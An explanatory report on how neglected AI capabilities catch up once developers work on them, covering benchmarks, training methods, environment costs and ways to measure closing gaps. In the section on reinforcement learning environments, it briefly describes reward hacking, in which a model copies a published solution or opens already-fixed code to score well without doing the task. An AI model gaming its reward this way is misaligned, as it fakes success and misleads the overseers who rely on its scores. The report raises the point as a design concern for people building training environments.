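# How fast neglected AI capabilities catch up once developers turn to them

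## What counts as a neglected capability and as catching up

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, improve unevenly. Some abilities lagged for years and then rose quickly once developers began to train for them, while others have stayed low despite heavy investment. To predict which course a low-scoring ability will take, one has to know why it scores low, which depends partly on how developers make the model and partly on how researchers test it.

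OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, is a good example. It got 50.6% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Guessing would give 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that on the full set of 448 questions from which these were drawn, people with a doctorate in the field, or working towards one, scored 65%, and skilled people from outside it scored 34% with web access and more than half an hour to spend. But GPT-4o failed at nearly everything when it had to operate an ordinary desktop computer. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave it 369 tasks in web browsers, spreadsheets, email programs and similar software. Working from screenshots, it completed 5.03% of them, compared with 72.36% for computer science students who had never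 used the software.

People in the field call this kind of unevenness "jagged". The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. In product development, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. On a brand-strategy case, where the solution depended on hints in interview notes, they tended to trust the model's faulty analysis. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard Business School, 2026) reports that 84.5% of consultants without GPT-4 found the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with it and 60% of those who had also had a short introduction to prompting. Both kinds of task resembled the consultants' daily work. The researchers deliberately chose a brand case beyond GPT-4's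 abilities, so the experiment shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

### How developers make a model and how researchers score it

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed a model a huge body of text, and often images and audio, and adjust it until it predicts that material well. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has wide knowledge, and its strengths depend on what the material covers. The web contains a great deal of writing about chemistry but very few records of where people click on a screen to sort a column, which probably explains much of GPT-4o's odd mix of strengths and weaknesses. Xie and colleagues found that models struggled most with turning a screenshot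 into exact mouse positions and with knowing how the programs work.

In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the model further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards. Training on rewards is called reinforcement learning: the model tries things, and the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well. This is simplest where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training. Neglect and attention probably have their largest effects in post-training, because developers have to decide what the model should get better at, whereas in pretraining it learns from whatever the data happens to contain.

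A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated task in which a model acts, software scores the outcome, and developers train the model on the score. OSWorld has this form, although it is best known as a test. A virtual computer starts in a prepared state. The model receives a picture of the screen and returns a line of code that moves the mouse or presses keys. This repeats with a new picture each time, for up to 15 steps in the 2024 experiments. A script then inspects the files or settings and returns a score between 0 and 1. Nine students spent about 1,800 hours making the 369 tasks, or roughly five hours each, which is a lot of work for a university group but very little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

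A finished model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The choice of harness can noticeably change how many tasks the model completes. *Agent Alpha* (2026) compares two harnesses on OSWorld, both running gpt-5-mini. The older one completed 54.29% of the tasks. The new one, which explores and compares several courses of action, completed 64.27% but took more than three times as long per task. The new harness's developers ran the comparison themselves.

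OSWorld and GPQA are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. To put scores in context, researchers usually add a human baseline, the result that a group of people achieved on the same tasks. How a model compares with humans depends heavily on which group was tested. A model that scored 50% on the full GPQA set would be well ahead of the skilled outsiders and well behind the experts. OSWorld's baseline comes from students new to the software. Office workers with ten years of practice in the same programs would presumably do better, which would widen the gap between models and humans.

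Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that scores are so high that the benchmark no longer separates one model from another. In 2024 OpenAI judged that two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, were saturated, and turned to the AIME, a competition for the strongest American school pupils. GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems on average, and the new o1 model solved 74%. Someone looking only at the easier tests would have thought there was little left to gain.

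### Neglect, effort and catch-up

A neglected capability is something that models do badly and that developers have so far put little dedicated data, training or engineering into. Poor performance alone does not make a capability neglected. Several companies have built models specially for robots, so robotics does not count as neglected, even though progress is slow and Bengio and colleagues still list household work among the things that general-purpose AI cannot usefully do.

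Redirected effort is a visible shift of data collection, training, staff or product work towards one capability. Judging whether the shift worked requires a reference level, which is the score used to measure the gap. This can be a human baseline or the score that models reach in a domain developers have served well, such as English when the question is how well a model handles Amharic.

A capability catches up when its gap to the reference level shrinks faster than it would from models' general improvement alone. Without this condition, almost any capability would qualify, because most scores rise as developers build better models. A model can catch up on one benchmark and still fail at harder or more realistic versions of the same work, and those failures are the remaining gap. For example, an agent (a model that pursues a goal over many steps) may do well on an uncluttered test website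 but fail on a real one because of a pop-up advertisement.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example close to this idea. The paper treats a model as jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one, so it converts each score to standard deviations above or below the human average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on the AIME and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above on the AIME and 0.47 above on ARC-AGI-1. The weak ability had gained about 1.5 standard deviations and the strong one only 0.3.

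Some of this apparent catch-up may be real, but the AIME score had almost no room to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro already solved 13.2 of the 15 problems, so a perfect score would have added only about half a standard deviation. With two tasks, one of them near its ceiling, the figures only illustrate a method, which is all Morris and colleagues claim. The figures also don't show whether Google made a special effort on visual puzzles between the two models.

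### Why a score can be low

Low scores have at least three causes, and each calls for a different forecast.

Sometimes a capability is weak because nobody has trained for it. Bengio and colleagues describe languages with little digital presence as "understudied and underoptimised", and cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The models have presumably seen less about daily life in Ethiopia, since it doesn't seem to be a harder subject.

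An ability can also develop unevenly when developers train a model for a different task that uses it. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), a network was trained on an artificial task, predicting the category of the next board in a sequence, which required certain sums. The network learned the sums unevenly, which explained some but not all of its wrong predictions. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) makes a more general, mathematical argument. It treats training as a finite budget of adjustments spread unevenly across abilities, and predicts that adding a training objective for an ability that received too little can revive it. The paper does not report what happened at any laboratory.

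In other cases the task is hard for present methods, and more effort of the usual kind may buy little. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk of October 2025, goes through several features that make a task hard in this sense:

- Nobody can easily check the result. Whether a business strategy was any good may take years to come out.
- The necessary context is hard to put into words. Toner's example is a colleague who manages grants at a university, with awkward software, outdated guidance, and a need to know whom to ask for an exception.
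- Somebody is trying to make the system fail, as in military use or anything open to the public web.
- The work is partly physical, like tinkering with laboratory equipment.

The third possibility is that the model has the ability but the test or the harness hides it. GPT-4o's score on OSWorld rose from 5.03% to 11.36%, without any retraining, when Xie and colleagues replaced the screenshots with a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen, including their positions. Getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, tools or light training, is called elicitation. Because there is always another prompt to try, it is very hard to prove that a model cannot do something. Even with the better input, GPT-4o scored 61 points below the students, so hidden ability explained only a small part of the gap, at least as far as that one change could reveal it.

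Hidden ability is also the easiest explanation to check, because researchers can change the harness or the form of the input and rerun the test. Telling a lack of training from a limit of the methods is much harder, because the two look the same until somebody makes a serious attempt to improve the capability. Toner's features help somewhat to distinguish them in advance, and they were fairly favorable for the OSWorld tasks: a script could check each result, most of the context was on the screen or in a file, nobody was trying to trick the model, and no task needed hands. Someone who applied this test in 2024 could reasonably have blamed missing training and expected scores to rise. But Toner gave her talk a year and a half after OSWorld appeared, when rapid progress in mathematics and coding was already visible, so her list should not count as a successful forecast.

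### Signs of neglect and of a shift in effort

Companies do not publish lists of the abilities they have ignored, so most evidence of neglect consists of abilities missing from their training reports and launch scores. OpenAI's launch page for o1, in September 2024, gave results for competition mathematics, programming, science questions, general knowledge and questions about images, but none for operating a computer. OSWorld, which tests that ability, had come out five months earlier. The omission suggests neglect but does not establish it, because a company may leave out a score that is embarrassing or have a project under way that is not ready to show. The same omission at several companies over a year or more would be much stronger evidence.

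Redirected effort leaves better evidence, such as a model built for the purpose, a new dataset, a named team or a product. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that companies had focused more on agents, especially for software engineering and computer use. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultants study, argues in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) that companies concentrate on whichever weakness is holding a whole system back, and that mathematics improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier. On this account, an inability that seems permanent can end with little warning. This is plausible, but the essay gives no dates or budgets to check it against.

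Laboratories disclose little about their training data, and what they do disclose is inconsistent, so outsiders mostly have to infer how large an effort was and when it began. They need evidence other than the benchmark score to do this. If a jump in the score were itself taken as evidence that the company had trained for it, the claim that effort produces catch-up could never turn out false. The jump might just as well come from test questions that ended up in the training data, a problem that most developers neither track nor disclose.

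Even a good sign that developers have turned to a capability can give the wrong start date. A product launch, for example, comes at the end of the work behind it, possibly long after the team began collecting data, so measuring from the launch overstates how fast the capability improved.

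## How developers raise a capability they had neglected

A developer that decides to work on a weak ability can do anything from rewriting a prompt to building a new model. It makes sense to try the easier options first, so the time an improvement takes depends largely on how many of them fail.

### Prompts and harnesses

Developers can change the prompt or the harness without training the model further. They pay for staff time and for running the model, and they can see the effect as soon as they rerun the test.

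Changing the harness can raise a model's score a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out for itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter specific to OpenAI's models, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). The adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The 99.9% run cost $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Every frontier model tested when the benchmark came out scored below 1%, so better models presumably explain most of the rise since then, and the adapter only the last part.

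A gain of this kind may disappear when someone uses the model with different software, and repairing a harness can change very little. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark of 100 positions that each have a single best move. Outside auditors found in October 2026 that several versions of Claude often used up their text allowance without submitting a move. Epoch switched to a harness that shows models how much allowance remains and requires a move when it runs out, but scores stayed broadly similar.

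### Pretraining data and the case of chess

If the model lacks the knowledge, a developer can add relevant material to the pretraining data or give existing material more weight. The data may be easy to get, as with chess games, which players have recorded in huge numbers. But the developer has to wait for the next pretraining run, or at least do more training, so the effect probably takes months to appear. Giving one subject a larger share of the data also weakens other skills, because it leaves a smaller share for the rest.

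Developers rarely disclose such choices, but chess is a partial exception. In Sequoia Capital's on-stage interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), the OpenAI co-founder recalled that chess had improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributed this to "a huge amount of chess data" that someone at OpenAI had decided to add to the pretraining set, whereas many people took it for general progress. He said he had seen the information about the added data on the internet, so he wasn't claiming inside knowledge.

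Better evidence comes from an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper by Burns and colleagues (2023). GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, written as lists of moves. Someone had selected them for quality, keeping only games between players rated 1800 or higher on the Elo scale, roughly the level of a strong club player. The appendix doesn't give the number of games or compare GPT-4's data with GPT-3.5's, which would be needed to support Karpathy's explanation. According to *Rauno's Shortform*, a blogger called Dynomight guessed that chess makes up 1–4% of the documents in OpenAI's training data. Its share of the text would be smaller, since records of chess games are short.

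An older-generation model complicates this account. In September 2023, half a year after GPT-4, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played chess well even though OpenAI described it as similar in ability to models from the GPT-3 era. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, wrote that until that week, good chess had required a system designed specifically for games. When Dynomight tested a range of models a year later, most were terrible, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played better than the newer chat models (Willison, 2024, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*).

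Prompt format explains part of this. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continues a text, and a list of moves is a natural text to continue, whereas a chat model receives the same list inside a conversation. With a lot of work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o close to the older model's level. Rauno notes that many of GPT-4's losses to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had come from illegal moves, and Dataconomy (2024) reports that misplaced spaces in the prompt were enough to disrupt play. The GPT-4o result suggests that chat training mostly hides the chess skill of OpenAI's models, although one of Dynomight's hypotheses was that it destroys the skill. In other companies' models, the versions before and after chat training differed much less, which again suggests that OpenAI's data was unusual.

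Model size also mattered. Burns and colleagues used only models from the GPT-4 family, and the larger ones solved more chess puzzles before any special training. Karpathy's account is plausible, but nobody has published the experiment that would settle it, which would compare two models trained identically except that only one had the games in its training data.

The added games also did not bring models up to the level of strong human players. In December 2025 the best frontier model solved less than 40% of Epoch's puzzles. Five human players each tried 20 of them, and the best two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%. Epoch describes the board position to the models without the moves that led to it, so skill at continuing game records may carry over poorly.

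### Demonstrations and synthetic data

A developer can also train a model on worked examples of the task. People write some of these examples, and models or other programs generate the rest, called synthetic data. Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, writes in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that to improve a model in one programming language, or in a niche of healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text about it, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase that text.

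With this approach, developers can train on a task once they have one good example of it, without building an automatic scorer. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. One founder told them that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer this approach because examples are easy to add to a training mix, while large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

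Costs for a single ability are hard to find. Miststack's *RL Environments* cites rough, second-hand estimates from the researcher Nathan Lambert that the cost of all Meta's post-training rose from under $1 million for the first LLaMA model in 2023 to over $50 million, with about 200 staff, for Llama 3.1. The training itself can be small. Burns and colleagues improved models at chess with five passes over 50,000 puzzles. Collecting good examples probably takes most of the time.

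The same experiment shows how demonstrations can mislead. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy puzzles, rated up to a cutoff set between 800 and 1300 Elo, and tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. Average accuracy rose, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well beyond the training puzzles. But on puzzles rated above 2000, the models did about as well as before the training or slightly worse, which the average alone would not show.

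### Reinforcement learning environments

Developers can let a model practise a task when software can score the result. In Barber and Denain's examples, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb's website, or build a spreadsheet table that matches a reference solution.

Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce what the better ones did, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 tries, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. An ability at 5% may be ready for this kind of training, whereas one at zero needs easier tasks or demonstrations first. But a 5% average can also come from a model that does a few tasks reliably and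 always fails the others.

The main danger is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. On a programming exercise, it may look up a published solution or open a later version of the code where the bug is already fixed. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations". Poor copies of real software are another problem. One laboratory researcher complained of many useless environments made from hastily generated, buggy websites.

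Barber and Denain collected prices as well:

- A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A few complex programming tasks reach $20,000.
- A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack about $300,000.
- Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

At these rates, a set of 369 tasks, the size of OSWorld, would cost between about $74,000 and $740,000. OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop its ChatGPT Agent, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. At $20,000 each, 500 copies would cost only $10 million. A laboratory can reuse the environments it buys to train later models, so the second round of training on an ability should be cheaper and quicker than the first. It is less clear how long the first round takes, though contracts priced by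 the quarter suggest months.

Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens (small units of text that models read and write), at $15 per million tokens. Each training run would then cost $480 per task, or $2,400 if the laboratory uses the task five times. Mechanize builds environments, so it has an interest in convincing laboratories that expensive tasks are worth the money, and a laboratory's own cost per token may well be below $15 per million.

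The best-known figure for total spending comes from The Information, a news site, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Anthropic's actual spending is not public. Even $1 billion would be small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

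So a large laboratory can probably afford to train one more ability this way. Interviewees said the difficulty is management. Experts are fairly easy to find, they said, but it is hard to make sure that hundreds of contractors produce sound tasks and don't just have a language model write them. Progress also depends on whether anyone at the laboratory cares about the ability. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Karpathy said models are uneven because their abilities depend on both whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care". He said laboratories have left many tasks that software could probably score out of training because the resulting skills would not be useful enough. Some of the unevenness still puzzled him. Leading models could reorganise a program of 100,000 lines, but when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, they recommended walking, although the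 car has to be there.

### Architecture and input format

Some weaknesses come from how a model is built or how it receives its input. Models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" partly because they receive text in chunks of several letters. Ng suspects a similar weakness in images, and writes that the way models convert them into tokens "still seems like a hack". Changes at this level, such as letting a model take in more text at once, usually need a new pretraining run or a long additional one. That makes them the slowest and most expensive option, and a developer may not know whether a change works at full scale until it has paid for the training.

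The benefit also tends to spread beyond the weak ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that technical advances shared across the field, including new architectures, cut the computing needed to reach a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Such advances raise both the weak ability and the reference level, so the weak ability's score can rise without the gap closing.

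### Whether one ability lifts the rest

How much of this work is necessary depends on how much training on one task improves performance on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a neglected capability would improve whenever developers raised that ability. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers would have to work on a neglected one directly.

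Epoch applied principal component analysis to its collected benchmark results. The method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component accounted for about half of that variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

A deep world would produce this pattern, but so would a contingent one in which every company works on everything at once because customers want it all. Epoch therefore looked at the second component, which gave positive weight to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its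 models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch counts this as slight evidence for the contingent view.

This evidence is limited. The component was of borderline statistical significance, and Epoch associated it with Claude only after seeing the result. The five lowest-scoring models all came from OpenAI, so the component could equally reflect OpenAI's priorities, though that would support the same conclusion. Epoch also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look tidier than it is.

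Correlations between benchmarks don't settle the question either. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Its notes on method give these two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.) Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test, which raises all the correlations, so the small difference between the two figures may not support the deep view.

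Mertens and colleagues come closer to separating general from targeted improvement. Across 809 models released up to March 2025, they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to the computing used in training. That fits the deep view, at least for a broad test like MMLU-Pro. On a test of difficult mathematics, computing explained about three quarters of frontier performance, but models differed more in how efficiently they used it. After allowing for the developer and release period, they found that inefficient models would need 41 times as much computing as efficient ones to get the same score on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as much on the mathematics test. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Their measure of computing depends on a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so it probably misses most of the reinforcement learning that has since become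 important.

Ng's letter is close to the contingent view. He writes that a model trained on practically the whole public web still has trouble using simple websites reliably, and that developers may have to build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. People need far less practice to learn to use many more websites. Ng accepts that models generalise to some extent, and expects this to contribute to rapid progress.

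There is also direct evidence of transfer. Anthropic trained an early computer-use model on a few simple programs, like a calculator and a text editor, and reported that the skill carried over to other software. In the chess experiment, training on easy puzzles helped with moderately harder ones and then stopped helping. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less than other tasks do. This evidence suggests that skills do transfer, but less to tasks that differ more from the training tasks, a result somewhere between Epoch's two worlds.

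Epoch proposes a better test, which is to check whether general capability correlates with scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has been trained on. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them.

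## How to measure the speed at which a gap closes

Asking the same five questions about each capability makes it easier to compare one case with another:

1. Was the capability neglected, or did models do badly at it despite serious work?
2. When did developers turn to it, judging by something other than the scores?
3. How far and how fast did scores then move, compared with the reference level and with other abilities over the same months?
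4. Does the gain hold on harder or more realistic tests?
5. What can models still not do?

### Three measures and an invented example

Suppose that the best model scores 10% on a test of some neglected ability, that people score 70%, and that 20 months later the best model scores 60%. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The share of the gap closed is the rise in the score divided by the original gap:

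(new − old) / (reference − old) = (60 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 83%

The half-life of the gap is the time it takes to halve, assuming it shrinks by the same proportion every month. Here the gap fell from 60 points to 10 in 20 months, to a sixth of its original size. That is about 2.6 halvings (log₂ 6), so the half-life is about 7.7 months (20 / 2.6).

If the human baseline came from experts who scored 90%, the same rise would close only 63% of the gap, with a half-life of about 14 months. Half-life can't measure progress after a model passes the baseline, because no gap remains.

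The change in log-odds needs no human baseline. The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If a score rises from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 60% (odds of 3 to 2), the log-odds rise from −2.2 to 0.4, a gain of 2.6.

Log-odds are useful because they give a way to allow for general improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of a model m on a benchmark b as

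score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The log-odds of the score are then simply α(C − D). If general capability rises, the log-odds rise by the same amount on any two benchmarks that are equally steep, wherever the scores started.

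Suppose that in the same 20 months, scores in a comparison domain rose from 40% to 65%, a log-odds gain of 1.0. Subtracting this from 2.6 leaves a gain of 1.6 beyond general improvement. In percentage points, the rises are 50 and 25, but their difference is hard to interpret because one point is a larger change in log-odds near the ends of the scale than in the middle.

Guessing can distort the log-odds on multiple-choice tests, so it is better to rescale the score to make the level expected from guessing zero. This turns GPT-4o's 50.6% on GPQA Diamond into 34%. Very low scores are also a problem, because a few lucky answers change the odds a lot. If the starting score in the example were 5%, which is only five fewer successes on a 100-task test, the log-odds gain would be 3.3 instead of 2.6. The share of the gap closed would hardly change, at 85%.

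### Choosing the start date

Suppose also that the developer began collecting data ten months before the first test result, when models would have scored about 10% as well. It launched a product eight months after that first result, when the best model scored 15%. The half-life then depends on which event starts the clock:

| Clock starts at | Months to reach 60% | Starting score | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
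| Data collection | 30 | 10% | 11.6 months |
| First test result | 20 | 10% | 7.7 months |
| Product launch | 12 | 15% | 4.9 months |

The same history gives half-lives that differ by more than a factor of two, depending on which date is used as the start. Estimating how soon an ability could rise after a company decides to work on it requires the longest half-life, measured from that decision, but usually only the launch date is public. When the start date is uncertain, a range is more honest than a single figure.

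Progress in the comparison domain has to be measured over the same months. If that domain was at 50% when the product launched, it gained 0.6 in the last 12 months, while the neglected ability gained 2.1. The neglected ability therefore gained 1.5 more, which is close to the earlier 1.6 but took little more than half the time.

### What the subtraction cannot show

A surplus of 1.6 suggests, but doesn't prove, that effort made the difference. For one thing, one benchmark may be steeper than the other. A benchmark is steep when its tasks are all about equally hard, because models then tend to go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them after a modest improvement. If the neglected ability's test were about two and a half times as steep as the comparison test, general improvement alone would explain the whole gain. Researchers can estimate steepness from the scores of many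 models. But Ho and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates are unreliable for new benchmarks where most models do badly, and the same is presumably true of steepness estimates. Benchmarks for neglected capabilities are often of this kind.

Gains in the comparison domain may not come only from general improvement either. Developers have worked hard on coding and mathematics, so subtracting gains in those domains probably understates the effect of work on a neglected ability. Training on the neglected ability could also improve performance in the comparison domain, as one would expect if Epoch's deep view is right.

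The most serious problem is probably timing. Developers have a reason to work on an ability once it starts to look achievable, and reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. Developers may therefore start work when scores were about to rise anyway, which would make their effort look more effective than it was. Choosing a different comparison domain does not remove this bias.

Comparing several developers that turned to the same ability at different dates would help. If one company's models jumped after its shift, while equally capable rivals didn't improve until after theirs, neither general improvement nor coincidence would convincingly explain the pattern. Ho and colleagues' statistical model suits this kind of test because it predicts each benchmark score from an AI model's general capability. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, and looked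 for AI models that did better or worse than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies had different priorities, and it doesn't include dates for when those priorities changed.

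### METR's comparison of time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures ability by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's best-known estimates come from software and research tasks. In July 2025, its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some way of estimating how long the tasks took people.

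The method assumes that the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount, β, each time the human time for a task doubles. Where METR had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it estimated both β and the horizon. Where it had only an overall score, as with OSWorld, it assumed a β of about 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce that score. The OSWorld horizon is therefore the overall score converted to another scale. If every task in the invented example took people equally long, the log-odds gain of 2.6 would equal about 4.3 doublings of the horizon at that β, or one every 4.6 months.

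Some of the human times were rough. For the MATH benchmark, one of the researchers timed himself on 28 problems. For LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, he relied on his memory of preparing for job interviews. METR asked readers to treat any single benchmark's result as fairly noisy.

The software and reasoning benchmarks had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On computer-use benchmarks, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, which put computer use roughly two years behind. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR calculated this from the distance users reported driving before they had to take over. The figure covers only Tesla, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead.

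Whether computer use was catching up in 2025 depends on the reference level. OSWorld scores were rising quickly towards the students' 72%, a fixed human baseline, but computer use wasn't catching up with software, because the two time horizons were doubling at the same rate and the ratio between them stayed constant. METR acknowledged that it had too few domains with short horizons to know whether to expect "catch-up growth or stagnation" in them.

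The method also requires that tasks that take people longer be harder for models. Video did not meet this requirement well enough, so METR left it out of its main results. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of half an hour to an hour. Even where the method works, the results depend heavily on the domain. Epoch AI repeated a colleague's point that the same analysis applied to chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days.

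*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of longer tasks, casts some doubt on the earlier computer-use figures. It compares five models' scores with the times two people recorded for each task. Short, routine tasks were still hard for the models if they required precisely timed actions or checking what was on the screen. The paper concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over "only partially" to computer use. This weakens METR's OSWorld estimate, which had to borrow its β from software tasks.

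*Think Fast* (2026) estimated horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across task categories, but several categories had few benchmarks, so the differences may be noise.

The software horizon has meanwhile become harder to use as a reference level. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. For other domains, it still refers readers to the 2025 study. Even with a precise measurement of computer use today, it would be difficult to say how far it lags behind software.

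### Catch-up between developers

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines whether companies improve most where they lag behind their rivals. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model's rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses, like a chess player's. The study covers eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, from March 2024 to September 2026.

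For each of 12 developers, Raman and colleagues looked at the moments when a new model replaced the old one as the company's best. There were 106 of these. They then related the improvement in each category to the old model's gap behind its best rival:

improvement = developer-and-category average + category-and-quarter average + β × gap + error

This β is unrelated to METR's. Its estimated value was 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.12, so a gap 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. It was 0.46 for releases in 2025 and 0.85 for those in 2026.

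Part of this catch-up could come from chance errors in the ratings. If an old model's rating is too low by chance, its gap looks too large, and so does the improvement that follows. Raman and colleagues corrected for this using the published uncertainty of the ratings, which lowered the estimate only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also randomly split 116,257 votes in half and rated the same models on each half. The false catch-up between the two halves was about 0.10, far below the estimated 0.48.

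The averages in the formula introduce a bias that neither check addresses. Each developer has only about nine releases, so a strong late model raises the developer's average and makes the earlier models look unusually weak just before the improvement. The true coefficient is probably somewhat lower than 0.48.

The formula adjusts for each developer's usual strength in a category, so β mainly describes recovery from gaps that are unusually large for that developer. It does not mean that each release closes half the gap. Weaknesses can persist, and 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed above or below expectation in every quarter.

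The coefficient is of very little use for a capability that the whole industry has neglected. It measures the gap to the best rival, which is zero if every model is equally bad at something. Most of the categories are also ones developers care about a great deal. The study has no data on spending, staff or training, so it can't show that companies put more effort into the areas where they lagged. They may have found it easier to improve there. Raman and colleagues show mathematically that diminishing returns can produce catch-up under certain conditions, but they say they can't identify the cause from their data.

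One result does fit the idea that neglected capabilities are easy to improve. In an analysis that separated a developer's own weakness from the strength of its rivals, catch-up was associated with the developer's weakness. There was no evidence that a stronger rival led to a better new model.

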